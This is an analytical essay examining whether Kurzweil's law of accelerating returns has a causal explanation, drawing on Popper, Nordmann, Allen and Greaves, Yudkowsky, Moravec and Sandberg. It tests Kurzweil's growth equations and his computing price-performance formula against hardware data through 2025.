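# Does accelerating technological progress have a causal explanation?

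## Kurzweil's law and the complaint that it names no cause

The law of accelerating returns is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that technology improves exponentially and that the rate of improvement itself rises. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, as with compound interest, so the doubling time stays the same. Kurzweil attributes the speed-up to a pattern he finds in evolutionary processes generally, including biological ones, in which each stage supplies better methods for the next. He uses the law to forecast the singularity, a time this century when technology changes too fast for unaided humans to follow.

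People have argued about the law ever since, and much of the argument concerns causes. Charts of computer prices or the dates of great inventions can at most show that progress sped up, not why. A forecaster who doesn't know why it sped up can't tell what would make it stop. A causal explanation would let us work out which change in conditions would have changed the trend, and by how much. Critics still complain that Kurzweil offers the trend without such an explanation.

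### The law as Kurzweil worded it

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolution "applies positive feedback", because the more capable methods from one stage of progress are used to create the next. In this kind of feedback loop, the output of a process speeds up the process itself, as when engineers use today's computers to design the next generation. Kurzweil holds that this loop makes the rate of progress rise exponentially, along with what he calls the "returns" of the process, such as its speed and cost-effectiveness.

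Investment creates another feedback loop, because people put more resources into improving a process like computing as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil concludes that the rate of exponential growth must itself grow exponentially. Under this double exponential growth, doubling times keep shrinking, but no value ever becomes infinite.

Kurzweil also accepts that any single method, which he calls a paradigm, has limits. His example is the shrinking of transistors on a chip. He expects each paradigm to deliver exponential growth until it exhausts its potential. On a chart, its progress forms an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. When one paradigm flattens, another takes over, and the overall curve keeps rising. Kurzweil counts integrated circuits as the fifth paradigm in computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

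The claim covers life on Earth as well as machines. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the major steps of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Human technology then overtook DNA as the faster process. Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress now doubles every decade. This gives his most famous figure, that one century will contain a little over 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, because its ten decades run at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times that rate.

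Kurzweil names two feedback loops, so the crude form of the complaint, that he names no cause, is false. He also asks what causes Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and considers a rival answer from Randy Isaac of IBM, who attributed it to the industry's expectations and goals. But Kurzweil's own answer is that Moore's law is one manifestation of the exponential growth of technology as an evolutionary process. This explains the trend in chips as part of a larger trend, but leaves the larger trend unexplained. His wording also gives no reason why a new paradigm should appear at about the time the old one gives out.

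A narrower complaint, which does deserve an answer, is that Kurzweil did not test his mechanism separately from the trend it should explain. The mechanism may well be real, but his evidence for the feedback loops is chiefly the acceleration itself. A separate test would need a measure of feedback that doesn't come from the speed of progress, such as how much faster engineers work with new design tools than with old ones. One could then check whether progress changed pace when that measure did.

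### Trends, laws and prophecies

The philosopher of science Karl Popper worked out the general form of this objection long before Kurzweil wrote. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against the belief that history develops by necessity towards a definite end, with Marxism as the leading example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, his argument starts from a logical difference between laws and trends. A law is universal, meaning that a certain result follows whenever certain conditions hold. A statement of a trend records that something went in a certain direction over a certain stretch of history. Trends can stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change, so a trend alone can't support a prediction. Popper listed "the intuitive observation of trends such as technical progress" among the things that had tempted people into historicism.

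Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints an example from Popper that shows most clearly what he wanted in place of trends. To explain why a thread broke, one needs a law (every thread of this structure breaks under more than one pound) and what Popper called initial conditions (this thread has that structure, and someone hung two pounds on it). Together these entail that the thread would break. They also entail that it would have held half a pound, and this second entailment makes the explanation causal.

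Popper allowed that trends can have explanations of this kind, but he insisted that an explained trend lasts only as long as its conditions do. Marx had described a tendency for the means of production to accumulate, and Popper remarked that one would hardly expect it to persist in a rapidly shrinking population. He advised continually trying to imagine conditions under which the trend would disappear, which he thought the historicist could not do.

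Kurzweil can meet part of this demand. His law has conditions: a species must make technology, tools must carry over from one round to the next, and somebody must be willing to pay. He also says that growth within a paradigm ends. But in his account the general trend survives every such ending, from the first cells onwards, which makes it close to what Popper called an absolute trend. Readers have taken it that way. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), for example, describes the law as a claimed proof that the singularity is "not just likely but inevitable".

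Two of Popper's other arguments are weaker objections to Kurzweil's law. Popper held that the history of life or of a society is a single unrepeated process, and that nobody can test a universal hypothesis on one instance. But technology isn't obviously one process. Aircraft, solar panels and computers have separate histories, as do societies that lost contact with each other, and these histories can serve as repeated instances. Popper also held that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. Kurzweil could answer that he forecasts only the pace of discovery, not its content. That seems fair, but he would then need to explain why unknown discoveries should arrive at a predictable rate, which is the kind of explanation his critics have been asking for.

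According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson (1980) objected that Popper showed neither that laws of social development cannot exist nor that Marx confused them with trends. If Hudelson is right, the law of accelerating returns could be a genuine law, but its proponents would still have to state the conditions under which it holds and test it under different ones.

The philosopher Mark Silcox applied the critique to the singularity in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*. Popper had distinguished prophecy, which announces that something will happen regardless, from technological prediction, which tells people what they would have to do to get a result. Silcox places the singularity on the border between the two, because its advocates regard it both as a product of human ingenuity and as a reflection of permanent limits on human reason. This mixture is a problem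 because a product of ingenuity has engineering steps that someone could list and check, while an event beyond the limits of our understanding has none.

### Extrapolation and the complexity brake

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, made a blunter charge in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). He writes that even if innovation has accelerated, the line to the singularity is "simple-minded extrapolation" of an existing pattern. One of his examples, the brain–machine interface, illustrates Popper's point on a scale small enough to check. In 2002 people could transmit 2 bits a minute from the brain to a computer, and four years later they could transmit 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts extrapolated from these figures and expected the interface to reach the speed of speech by 2020. They ignored how hard a user has to concentrate to send each bit, which the curve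 did not show.

Nordmann also doubts the acceleration itself, though on weaker evidence. He compares his own life since 1956 with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and atomic power arrive while child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent. The comparison is striking, but anyone could add more examples to either side. His point about the long-run productivity chart is stronger. The chart is almost flat until about 1750 and then rises steeply. Capitalism spread in the same period, with new markets and a finer division of labour, and Nordmann argues that growth from those sources is not the same thing as technological progress. Kurzweil's curves alone don't rule out this rival cause.

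Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the mechanism behind Kurzweil's law in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), which disputes his expectation of a singularity by 2045. According to *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, they argue that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To write the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build an equivalent from scratch. Any of these routes would require science to speed up enormously, and Allen and Greaves saw no sign that it was doing so.

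They also gave a reason why it wouldn't, which they called the complexity brake. In passages reprinted on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, they say that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories have to become. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example of the brain, which gets harder to understand as researchers look closer and find more neural variation.

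Allen and Greaves's complexity brake is also a feedback loop, but one that slows progress. Better instruments make the next discovery easier, while past discoveries leave harder ones to be made. Both effects surely operate, and whether progress accelerates depends on which is stronger. Neither Kurzweil nor Allen and Greaves measured this. As AI Impacts observes, nobody can evaluate Allen and Greaves's claims about slow progress without comparable measures of progress in brain science and in AI, and their article offers only qualitative ones. Part of their argument also looks weaker now, because AI research advanced a long way after 2011 without a detailed theory of the brain.

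### Kurzweil's reply, and what thermodynamics has that the law lacks

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that his critics had apparently not read his 2005 book and cited only the 2001 essay. Allen and Greaves had stressed that discovery is irregular, with unpredictable flashes of insight between long stretches of slow laboratory work. Kurzweil replied that thermodynamics also finds lawful regularity in chaotic events. Nobody can predict where a given gas particle will go, yet the gas as a whole behaves predictably. The overall pace of technology might likewise be lawful even if single inventions are erratic.

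The comparison answers the point about irregularity, since unpredictable parts can add up to a predictable whole. But it also sets a standard that the law of accelerating returns doesn't meet, because physicists know why gases are regular. Statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives bulk behaviour from the motion of particles, starts with molecules of known mass striking the walls of a box and adds up the momentum they transfer to get the pressure. One can check the consequences separately. For example, doubling the number of molecules in the box at the same temperature doubles the pressure. The theory also shows that the simple gas law will fail when molecules are so crowded that their size and mutual attraction begin to matter.

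It also accounts for the smoothness. Random variation among N independent particles is roughly 1/√N of the total, so for 10²² molecules it is about one part in a hundred billion. Kurzweil has no comparable explanation for inventors. Laboratories and firms are far fewer than molecules and far from independent, since they copy one another and draw on the same funds. Nordmann notes that those in the chip industry adopted Moore's law as a road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it.

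The lack of a known cause does not by itself discredit Kurzweil's law. Nineteenth-century physicists relied on the laws of thermodynamics before they had a settled theory of molecules. But those laws earned trust because people had tested them in experiments on many engines and gases, deliberately changing the temperature and pressure. A gas in a sealed box is also the kind of system for which Popper thought long-range prediction possible, because it is well isolated, stationary and recurrent. He said that modern society is surely not such a system.

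In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example of how much the parts can matter. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The rate of such a reaction depends on the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In Fermi's uranium pile that number was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons are released late, by the breakdown of short-lived fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 by themselves, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium, and he had his colleagues draw out the control rod a little at a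 time. Someone who kept adding uranium and knew only the past neutron levels would have had no warning that the pile was about to go critical.

### Why a forecaster needs the cause

Economists ran into a version of this in the 1970s. The Phillips curve was an observed trade-off in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment. According to Yudkowsky, the economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that the curve came from a time when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed gave that up to push unemployment lower, employers and employees came to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. More generally, a relation observed under one set of conditions can fail under another. To predict whether it will, one needs to know the deeper facts that produce it and don't change with policy, such as people's preferences and resource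 constraints.

Kurzweil's record covers a period in which human brains of essentially constant design did all the research and the number of researchers grew. If either of these background conditions changes, the curve may change too, as easily upward as downward.

Kurzweil's chart extended the historical trend in computing power past the point where a $1,000 computer would match one human brain, to the point where it would match a billion. Yudkowsky once asked him in person why the trend should stay the same once minds that powerful were doing the engineering. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence was exactly what would provide the fuel for Moore's law to continue, and he seemed to suggest that the engineering might get harder at the same rate as the engineers got better. Yudkowsky doesn't hold him to an off-the-cuff answer, and adds that Kurzweil may have changed his position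 since. Still, the answer illustrates the complaint well, because it lets the size of the cause be whatever the curve requires.

Yudkowsky would start with the engineers. If human researchers working at a constant speed double computing speed every 18 months, then researchers running on those computers would think twice as fast after the first 18 months. Their next doubling would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5, so computing speed would become infinite at 36 months. He does not believe this as a quantitative estimate, but he does believe that progress would speed up. If engineers make the chips, faster engineers should make better chips sooner, and it would be an odd coincidence if chips became much harder to build just when machines took over the research.

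This applies Lucas faithfully, with calendar time as the surface variable and researchers' thinking time as the deeper one. But it works only where thinking time is the bottleneck, the input that limits the speed of the whole process, and Yudkowsky discusses cases where it isn't. High-energy physicists wait for accelerators, and astronomers who thought twice as fast might merely be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". He also points out that most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, which suggests that people are scarcer than equipment in most fields. If instruments became the limit, investors would also shift money towards faster ones, but these would take time to build. By 2013 he no longer expected chip speed to play much part in AI systems improving themselves, and expected the gains to come from better algorithms instead.

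Yudkowsky has an imaginary opponent raise a harder objection, that we can count transistors on a chip but nobody measures "difficulty" or "knowledge". The economist Robin Hanson seriously makes the same objection. He writes that it is "easy, way too easy" to generate new mechanisms and abstractions, and he wants to see them prove useful on familiar topics before anybody relies on them for the far future. That seems right, and it applies to Yudkowsky as much as to Kurzweil. Lucas's argument gives a reason to expect that a curve may break when its conditions change, but it doesn't support any particular explanation of what produces the curve.

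### The shapes that feedback can produce

The 18, 9 and 4.5 months come from one particular strength of feedback. Weaker feedback produces quite different curves, and a single equation covers the main ones:

dy/dt = y^a

Here y is the level of some technology, for instance calculations per dollar relative to a starting year, and dy/dt is the rate at which it increases. The number a is the feedback exponent. It measures how strongly the level already reached raises the speed of further progress. Starting from y = 1, the equation gives these waiting times for successive doublings:

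| Feedback exponent | First doubling | Second | Third | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | equal additions, no feedback |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | percentage growth slows |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | exponential |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | hyperbolic |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−a) times as long as the one before. When the exponent a is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The doubling times of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on add up to 1, so y reaches infinity at time 1. Growth is called hyperbolic when its equation reaches infinity at a finite time. No real technology can grow to infinity, so a hyperbolic equation can hold only until some limit it leaves out takes effect.

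Yudkowsky's computerized researchers are the case of exponent 2. Chip speed rises in proportion to itself, as in any exponential process, and again in proportion to how fast the researchers think, which is chip speed once more. (His 36 months assume that the researchers get their new chips only at the end of each doubling. If they upgraded continuously, the same equation would run to infinity in about 26.)

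With an exponent of 0.5, better technology advances faster in absolute terms, but its percentage growth still slows. People often overlook this possibility. Showing that tools help to make better tools establishes only that the exponent is above 0, and Kurzweil needs it to be at least 1, or else some further cause that makes up the difference.

An exponent close to 1 is also hard to read off a chart, so a short record may not reveal whether a process will fade or explode. An exponent of 0.9 gives a first doubling in 0.72 time units and an exponent of 1.1 gives one in 0.67, a gap that ordinary scatter in the data could hide. But the tenth doubling takes 1.34 units with an exponent of 0.9 and 0.36 with an exponent of 1.1.

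So far the equation has treated research effort as constant, which in history it hardly ever was. With R for research effort, meaning the people and money at work on the problem, it becomes:

dy/dt = R × y^a

This addition weakens arguments from curves more than anything Popper wrote, because it shows that different causes can produce the same curve. Suppose technology A has an exponent of 1 and constant effort, so feedback alone makes it grow exponentially. Technology B has an exponent of 0, and so no feedback, but its backers increase their effort exponentially, at the same percentage rate at which A improves. If both start from 1, their curves are identical, doubling every 0.69 time units.

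If we hold the effort behind B constant once both technologies reach 8, A keeps doubling every 0.69 units of time. B adds 8 per unit of time from then on, so its next doubling takes 1 unit, the following one 2, then 4. The change in effort reveals a difference between A and B that no study of the earlier curve could have shown.

Kurzweil's resource loop belongs in this equation too. If the exponent is 1 and effort doubles once per time unit, successive doublings of the technology take 0.57, 0.41 and 0.32 time units, which is double exponential growth. If effort instead rises in proportion to the level of the technology, R is proportional to y, so the exponents add up to 2 and the growth is hyperbolic. His sentence about greater resources following greater cost-effectiveness would fit either reading, but he plainly intends the first, in which growth stays finite. He wrote in the 2001 essay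 that growth rates at the singularity "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, explains that he takes the word from the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see, and not from a point of infinity.

Research productivity is the percentage improvement in a technology divided by the research effort behind it. In the equation it equals y^(a−1), so as the technology advances, it falls if a is below 1, stays constant if a is 1, and rises if a is above 1. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks research productivity is very low. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he accepts that past results feed into current research and that the number of scientists and engineers has grown exponentially, but argues that scientific progress has still been linear. Yudkowsky suspects that in many fields, exponentially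 growing investment produces a roughly constant amount of progress each year. He suggests that newcomers may lower the average contribution. Another possible explanation is that the easier science was done first.

Whether they are right depends heavily on what y stands for. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, writes on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that a ten-billion-fold improvement in computing has not made people ten billion times happier. Each further doubling of computing power can help a little with finding drugs or evaluating treatments, but the gains in health look to him more like his savings account than like Moore's law. According to Yudkowsky, exponentially more computing power for a fixed chess program yields only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. He concludes from a long list of such cases that one shouldn't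 expect a single law of returns. At the least, anyone who claims that "technology" accelerates has to name the quantity, because one quantity can grow very fast while another that depends on it grows slowly.

### Four questions for any proposed cause

Critics and defenders of the law mostly agree that tools help to make tools. Turning that into a causal explanation of the acceleration requires answering four questions, which also apply to any other proposed cause, such as population or investment.

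1. Did anyone measure the cause independently of the trend? Yearly patent counts often serve as evidence of accelerating progress, but Chollet objects that they measure how many people work in a field and not how fast it moves. An inventor's "feedback", inferred from the speed of invention, cannot then explain that speed.

2. Did the trend move when the cause moved? Two quantities that both rise smoothly for a century will correlate whether or not one drives the other. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, events outside the researchers' control that change a suspected cause while leaving rival causes largely alone. A war that multiplies production might be one, or a rising sea that cuts an island off from its neighbours.

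3. Is the cause large enough? With no feedback, effort that grows by 5 percent a year can in the long run sustain improvement of only 5 percent a year. If the technology improves by 40 percent, growing effort is at best part of the explanation, and the rest has to come from feedback or from something nobody has listed yet.

4. Can one exclude the rival causes? Since about 1750 tools, markets, population and the number of scientists have all grown together. A curve that fits one of them will usually fit the others nearly as well, so a good fit counts for little until somebody finds a time or a place where they came apart.

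## Kurzweil's equations for accelerating computing power

Kurzweil also describes his feedback loops mathematically. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, derives the acceleration of computing from a few short equations and adds a formula that he matched to a century of machines. The equations define his proposed cause precisely, and the formula is definite enough to check against hardware sold since then.

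### Knowledge and computing power

Kurzweil works with three quantities. V is the power of computation, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is "world knowledge", meaning what people know about designing and building computers, and t is time. He assumes that

V = c1 × W

dW/dt = c2 × V

where c1 and c2 are constants. According to the upper line, engineers who know twice as much build machines that are twice as powerful for the money. According to the lower one, twice the computing power brings in new knowledge twice as fast. Substituting one into the other gives

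dW/dt = c1 × c2 × W

W grows in proportion to itself, with a feedback exponent of exactly 1, so both W and V grow exponentially. If c1 × c2 were 0.35 per year, for instance, both would double about every two years.

Kurzweil gives no unit for W, which weakens his derivation. Because V is proportional to W at every moment, W is just V on another scale. One could remove W and write that computing power grows at a rate proportional to its current level, which restates exponential growth without explaining it. W could help explain the growth only if someone measured it independently of V.

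### Spending that grows by assumption

A constant doubling time does not match Kurzweil's data. By his account computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it, and every year by 2005. To reproduce this he adds N, the resources that people deploy for computation:

N = c3 × e^(c4 × t)

dW/dt = c2 × N × V

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now c1 × c2 × N. Because N rises by a steady percentage each year, the growth rate does too, and the solution is a double exponential:

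W = W0 × exp[(c1 × c2 × c3 / c4) × e^(c4 × t)]

All the acceleration comes from the equation for N. If N is held constant, the curve is a plain exponential. But the equation for N contains neither V nor W, so in the model spending would keep rising at the same rate even if computers stopped improving. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil had described spending as part of a feedback loop, in which better value attracts more money. He leaves this feedback out of his equations and assumes the growth in spending instead.

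Sandberg noticed the same gap in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He finds it unclear why the resources shouldn't grow with knowledge, for example because knowledge enlarges the economy that pays for them. Kurzweil himself writes in the appendix that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow. If N rose in proportion to W, growth would be hyperbolic, meaning that W would become infinite in a finite time. The same would happen if N rose much more slowly. If N rose only as the tenth root of W, W would take ten times as long to become infinite, with the constants and the starting value of W set to 1.

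Kurzweil describes recessions, including the Great Depression, as a weak cycle on top of exponential growth, after which the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been. He doesn't discuss that, under his spending equation, a temporary fall in spending would leave computing power below its old path even after spending recovered. The logarithm of knowledge in his model adds up all past spending, so if spending (N) fell for some years and then returned to its old path, computing power would stay a fixed percentage below its own old path unless a period of extra spending made up the loss. The Depression might therefore have served as a test of the equation, given records of what people spent on calculating machines in the 1930s and how fast the machines improved.

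### Moravec's equations

The roboticist Hans Moravec had already tried equations of this kind, with the same V and W, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). The paper took up an idea of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who expected progress to speed up drastically once intelligence greater than ours was driving it. Moravec began with a different link between knowledge and speed, V = exp(W), in which each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers.

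His reason was that independent innovations multiply. Suppose one team finds an algorithm that needs half the computation, another finds a processor design that gets twice the computation from the same number of gates, and a third fits twice as many gates into the same space. Together they make computing eight times as powerful. If each innovation instead added an amount equal to the original power, computing would be only four times as powerful.

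Moravec then varied who does the research and how strongly knowledge raises speed:

| Link from knowledge to speed | Who adds to knowledge | Growth of computer speed |
|---|---|---|
| V = exp(W) | people, at a steady pace | exponential |
| V = exp(W) | computers, in proportion to V | infinite at a finite date |
| V = exp(W) | people and computers | near-exponential at first, then infinite at a finite date |
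| V = W | people and computers | exponential |
| V = W² | people and computers | infinite at a finite date |

If innovations multiply, steady human work produces what Moravec calls "a regular Moore's law" without any contribution from computers. Kurzweil gets the same curve from feedback, with innovations that only add up. Moravec's mixed case of human and computer work is especially difficult for forecasters, because it would look like progress without feedback until computers began to do a large share of the work.

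Moravec tried V = W² because he supposed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow with knowledge. Kurzweil's model has nearly the same ingredients, but it makes spending on computers depend on time rather than on knowledge. This is why computing power becomes infinite at a finite date in Moravec's model and not in Kurzweil's.

Moravec thought V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger body of knowledge may take more computation. He tried replacing W in the exponent with its square root and then its fourth root, but the infinity remained. In the exponential family he tried, it disappeared only when he weakened the dependence of V on W all the way to V = W.

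### Why Kurzweil stops short of infinity

Kurzweil calls V = W a conservative assumption, again on the ground that innovations multiply. A conservative assumption normally lowers an estimate, but the rule he considers closer to the truth would change the kind of growth. In both of the examples he works out, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. If it grows at the rate C^W, with C above 1, it rises slowly at first. If it grows at the rate W^a, with a above 1, it becomes infinite sooner the larger a is.

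He rejects both, because "it is hard to imagine infinite knowledge" when matter and energy are apparently finite, and because the trends so far match a double exponential. The argument from finite resources would also count against his own formula, which gives about 10^58 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2100, and even against an ordinary exponential, which would eventually outgrow any fixed stock of matter. Sandberg points out that theories of gravity contain infinities as well. These infinities mark where the theories stop applying, and physicists still rely on the theories elsewhere. The same could be true of a hyperbolic equation for computing.

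That leaves the match with past data, and Kurzweil goes on to look for a mechanism that would produce the shape he sees there. He proposes that knowledge grows at the rate W + W × ln W, and takes the logarithm from the value of networks. When the internet doubles in size, he argues, its value to each user rises but does not double, so a network of n users is worth about n × log n. (His solution, W = exp(e^t), is slightly off. Sandberg gives the correct one, exp(e^t − 1), which is also a double exponential.)

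Sandberg notes that squaring the logarithm brings the infinity back, as does raising it to any power above 1. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had valued a network at n², and a growth rate of W² also leads to infinity. Kurzweil may be right that Metcalfe's figure is too high, but he gives no reason why the value of the internet to its users should determine how fast engineers learn to build computers.

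The resource loop could work if spending rose by a fixed amount each time knowledge doubled. Spending would then follow the logarithm of W, and the closed loop would give a double exponential without assuming in advance how any quantity grows over time. But Kurzweil neither states nor tests this specific claim about how investors respond to progress.

The 2001 essay is further evidence that Kurzweil did not get the curve from the equations. As printed there, the solution with growing spending has an exponent proportional to t², so the growth rate rises by equal amounts each year. Sandberg's survey repeats this mistake, and the 2005 appendix corrects it. But the formula Kurzweil matched to the data was a true double exponential in both versions, so he had that shape before he had the right solution to his model.

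### How much depends on the assumed feedback

Some economists have chosen growth equations in much the same way. According to Sandberg, Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen modeled technological knowledge as growing at a rate proportional to some power of itself. They ruled out any history in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time or starts from zero at a finite date in the past. Only an exponent of exactly 1 avoids both outcomes, so they concluded that knowledge grows exponentially. Sandberg objects that nobody should expect such a simplified model to hold for all time.

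Other models in his survey predict different outcomes. If the universe contains only a limited number of useful facts, and the remaining ones get harder to find, knowledge follows an S-curve and levels off. At the other extreme, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff proposed a model in 1985 in which machines about as capable as human computer scientists join the research community as fast as money can buy them. The larger this community grows, the faster the price of computing falls, and the more new machines the same money buys.

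Solomonoff's model also reaches infinity, and Sandberg gives dates for this, assuming that computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years. At one level of spending, it takes less than 5 years. With a tenth of that money it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, more than 21. Cutting the budget by 99 percent thus delays the infinity by less than two decades, whereas no budget could produce one in the S-curve model. The assumed feedback matters far more here than the input numbers.

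Sandberg concludes that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth, and that the main question is whether models closely tied to reality behave this way. He also warns that people who already believe in a certain kind of singularity are more likely to fit equations that contain one, which biases the choice of models.

### What the fitted formula implies about the past

Kurzweil's formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

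S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 1900 the outer exponent is 6 − 11, or −5, so $1,000 bought one calculation every 100,000 seconds, a little more than a day. For 2000 it is 20.4 − 11, or 9.4, which makes about 2.5 billion calculations a second. The 2001 essay plots 49 famous calculators and computers from this period. Working through the formula gives these values:

| Start of year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
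|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 0.91 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 0.88 |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 0.66 |

Kurzweil estimates that a functional simulation of one human brain would take 10^16 calculations per second, so he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. Simulating the whole human race, at ten billion brains, would take 10^26 calculations per second, which he expected $1,000 to buy in 2049.

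The formula can also be used to check Kurzweil's equations, in which the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending on computation. In the formula, the growth rate rises by a factor of 20.40/6.00, or 3.4, per century. If both hold, spending grew only 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000. Kurzweil puts spending at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005, which implies nearly $300 billion a year around 1900. That figure is absurdly high for a time when the machines on his chart were electromechanical calculators for the US census.

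If spending rose a thousandfold or more over the century, his equations predict far more acceleration than he found. Something must have offset most of the effect. Perhaps each extra dollar bought less progress, or knowledge became harder to add to, but his model includes neither possibility.

The data don't settle the shape of the growth curve either. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues examined six long data series on storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the machines that set a new record, and in all six they could reject a constant doubling time. This supports Kurzweil's claim that progress in information technology had sped up.

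They then compared three accelerating curves: a hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential, and a pair of ordinary exponentials with one change in growth rate between them. They scored each curve on its fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. The pair of exponentials beat the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four. But the differences in score were too small to rank the curves, even though the curves diverge widely when extended a few decades.

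Nagy and colleagues also suggest a mechanism that needs no feedback, in which better computers aren't used to build the next ones. Suppose each record-breaking innovation depends on many separate components and arrives when the last of them is ready. With some further assumptions about costs, progress can be exponential, hyperbolic or slower than exponential, depending on how the completion times are distributed.

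Progress was also less smooth than the formula implies. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, the economist William Nordhaus found in 2001 that computing power per dollar had improved by 55 percent a year since 1940. But the rate was under 30 percent in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80 percent after 1980. In Kurzweil's formula, the rate rises steadily from 42 percent in 1960 to 57 percent in 1980.

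### The formula after 2005

Comparing the formula with recent hardware requires deciding what counts as a calculation. Chips can work with numbers of 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and they can do more operations per second with shorter numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit operations throughout so that old and new graphics chips are comparable, but newer chips often run faster in less precise formats. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman measures speed per chip in 16-bit operations and notes that special number formats and circuits for AI brought gains beyond that trend.

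In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil specifies that his figures from 2000 onwards assume the simple calculations in the connections of a neural network, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. The 2005 appendix keeps the formula and the dates but doesn't repeat this condition. Low-precision AI arithmetic is therefore the fairest comparison, and also the most favourable to him.

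Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates how much computing power the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought since 2023. It measures this in bit-operations, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, which is equivalent to 1.75 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second for $1,000. Kurzweil's formula gives about 630 times as many for that date. The formula reaches the actual figure in mid-2017, so hardware was more than eight years behind it.

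Google's TPU v6e, the best value in Epoch AI's data, still falls short by a factor of about 240. Its listed price is what Google pays to have it made, which understates the gap. Adjusting for inflation since 2000 would narrow these gaps by less than a factor of two. Epoch AI uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, and real programs run slower, so using actual speeds would widen them.

Kurzweil's newer figures also fall short of his 2005 formula. The chart of computing price-performance in his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) reaches about 130 billion calculations per second per dollar with a Google AI chip from 2023. That is 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000, about one-eightieth of what the formula gives for the start of that year.

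An internet forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), nevertheless claims that the old curve held through 2023. Its example, the AMD RX 7600 consumer graphics card, performed 21.4 trillion 32-bit operations a second and sold for about $270. That is 7.9 × 10^13 operations a second per $1,000, roughly 1/140 of what the formula predicts. The scale of such charts may explain the disagreement. A chart that follows the formula from 1900 to 2100 spans 63 powers of ten, so a hundredfold shortfall takes up about 3 percent of its height.

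Kurzweil's law depends more on the acceleration of computing power than on its level, since a curve can start too high and still have the right shape. But the doubling times have not kept shrinking. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, a figure its *Trends in AI* (2026) still gives. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.3. Kurzweil's formula predicts that it would more than double every year.

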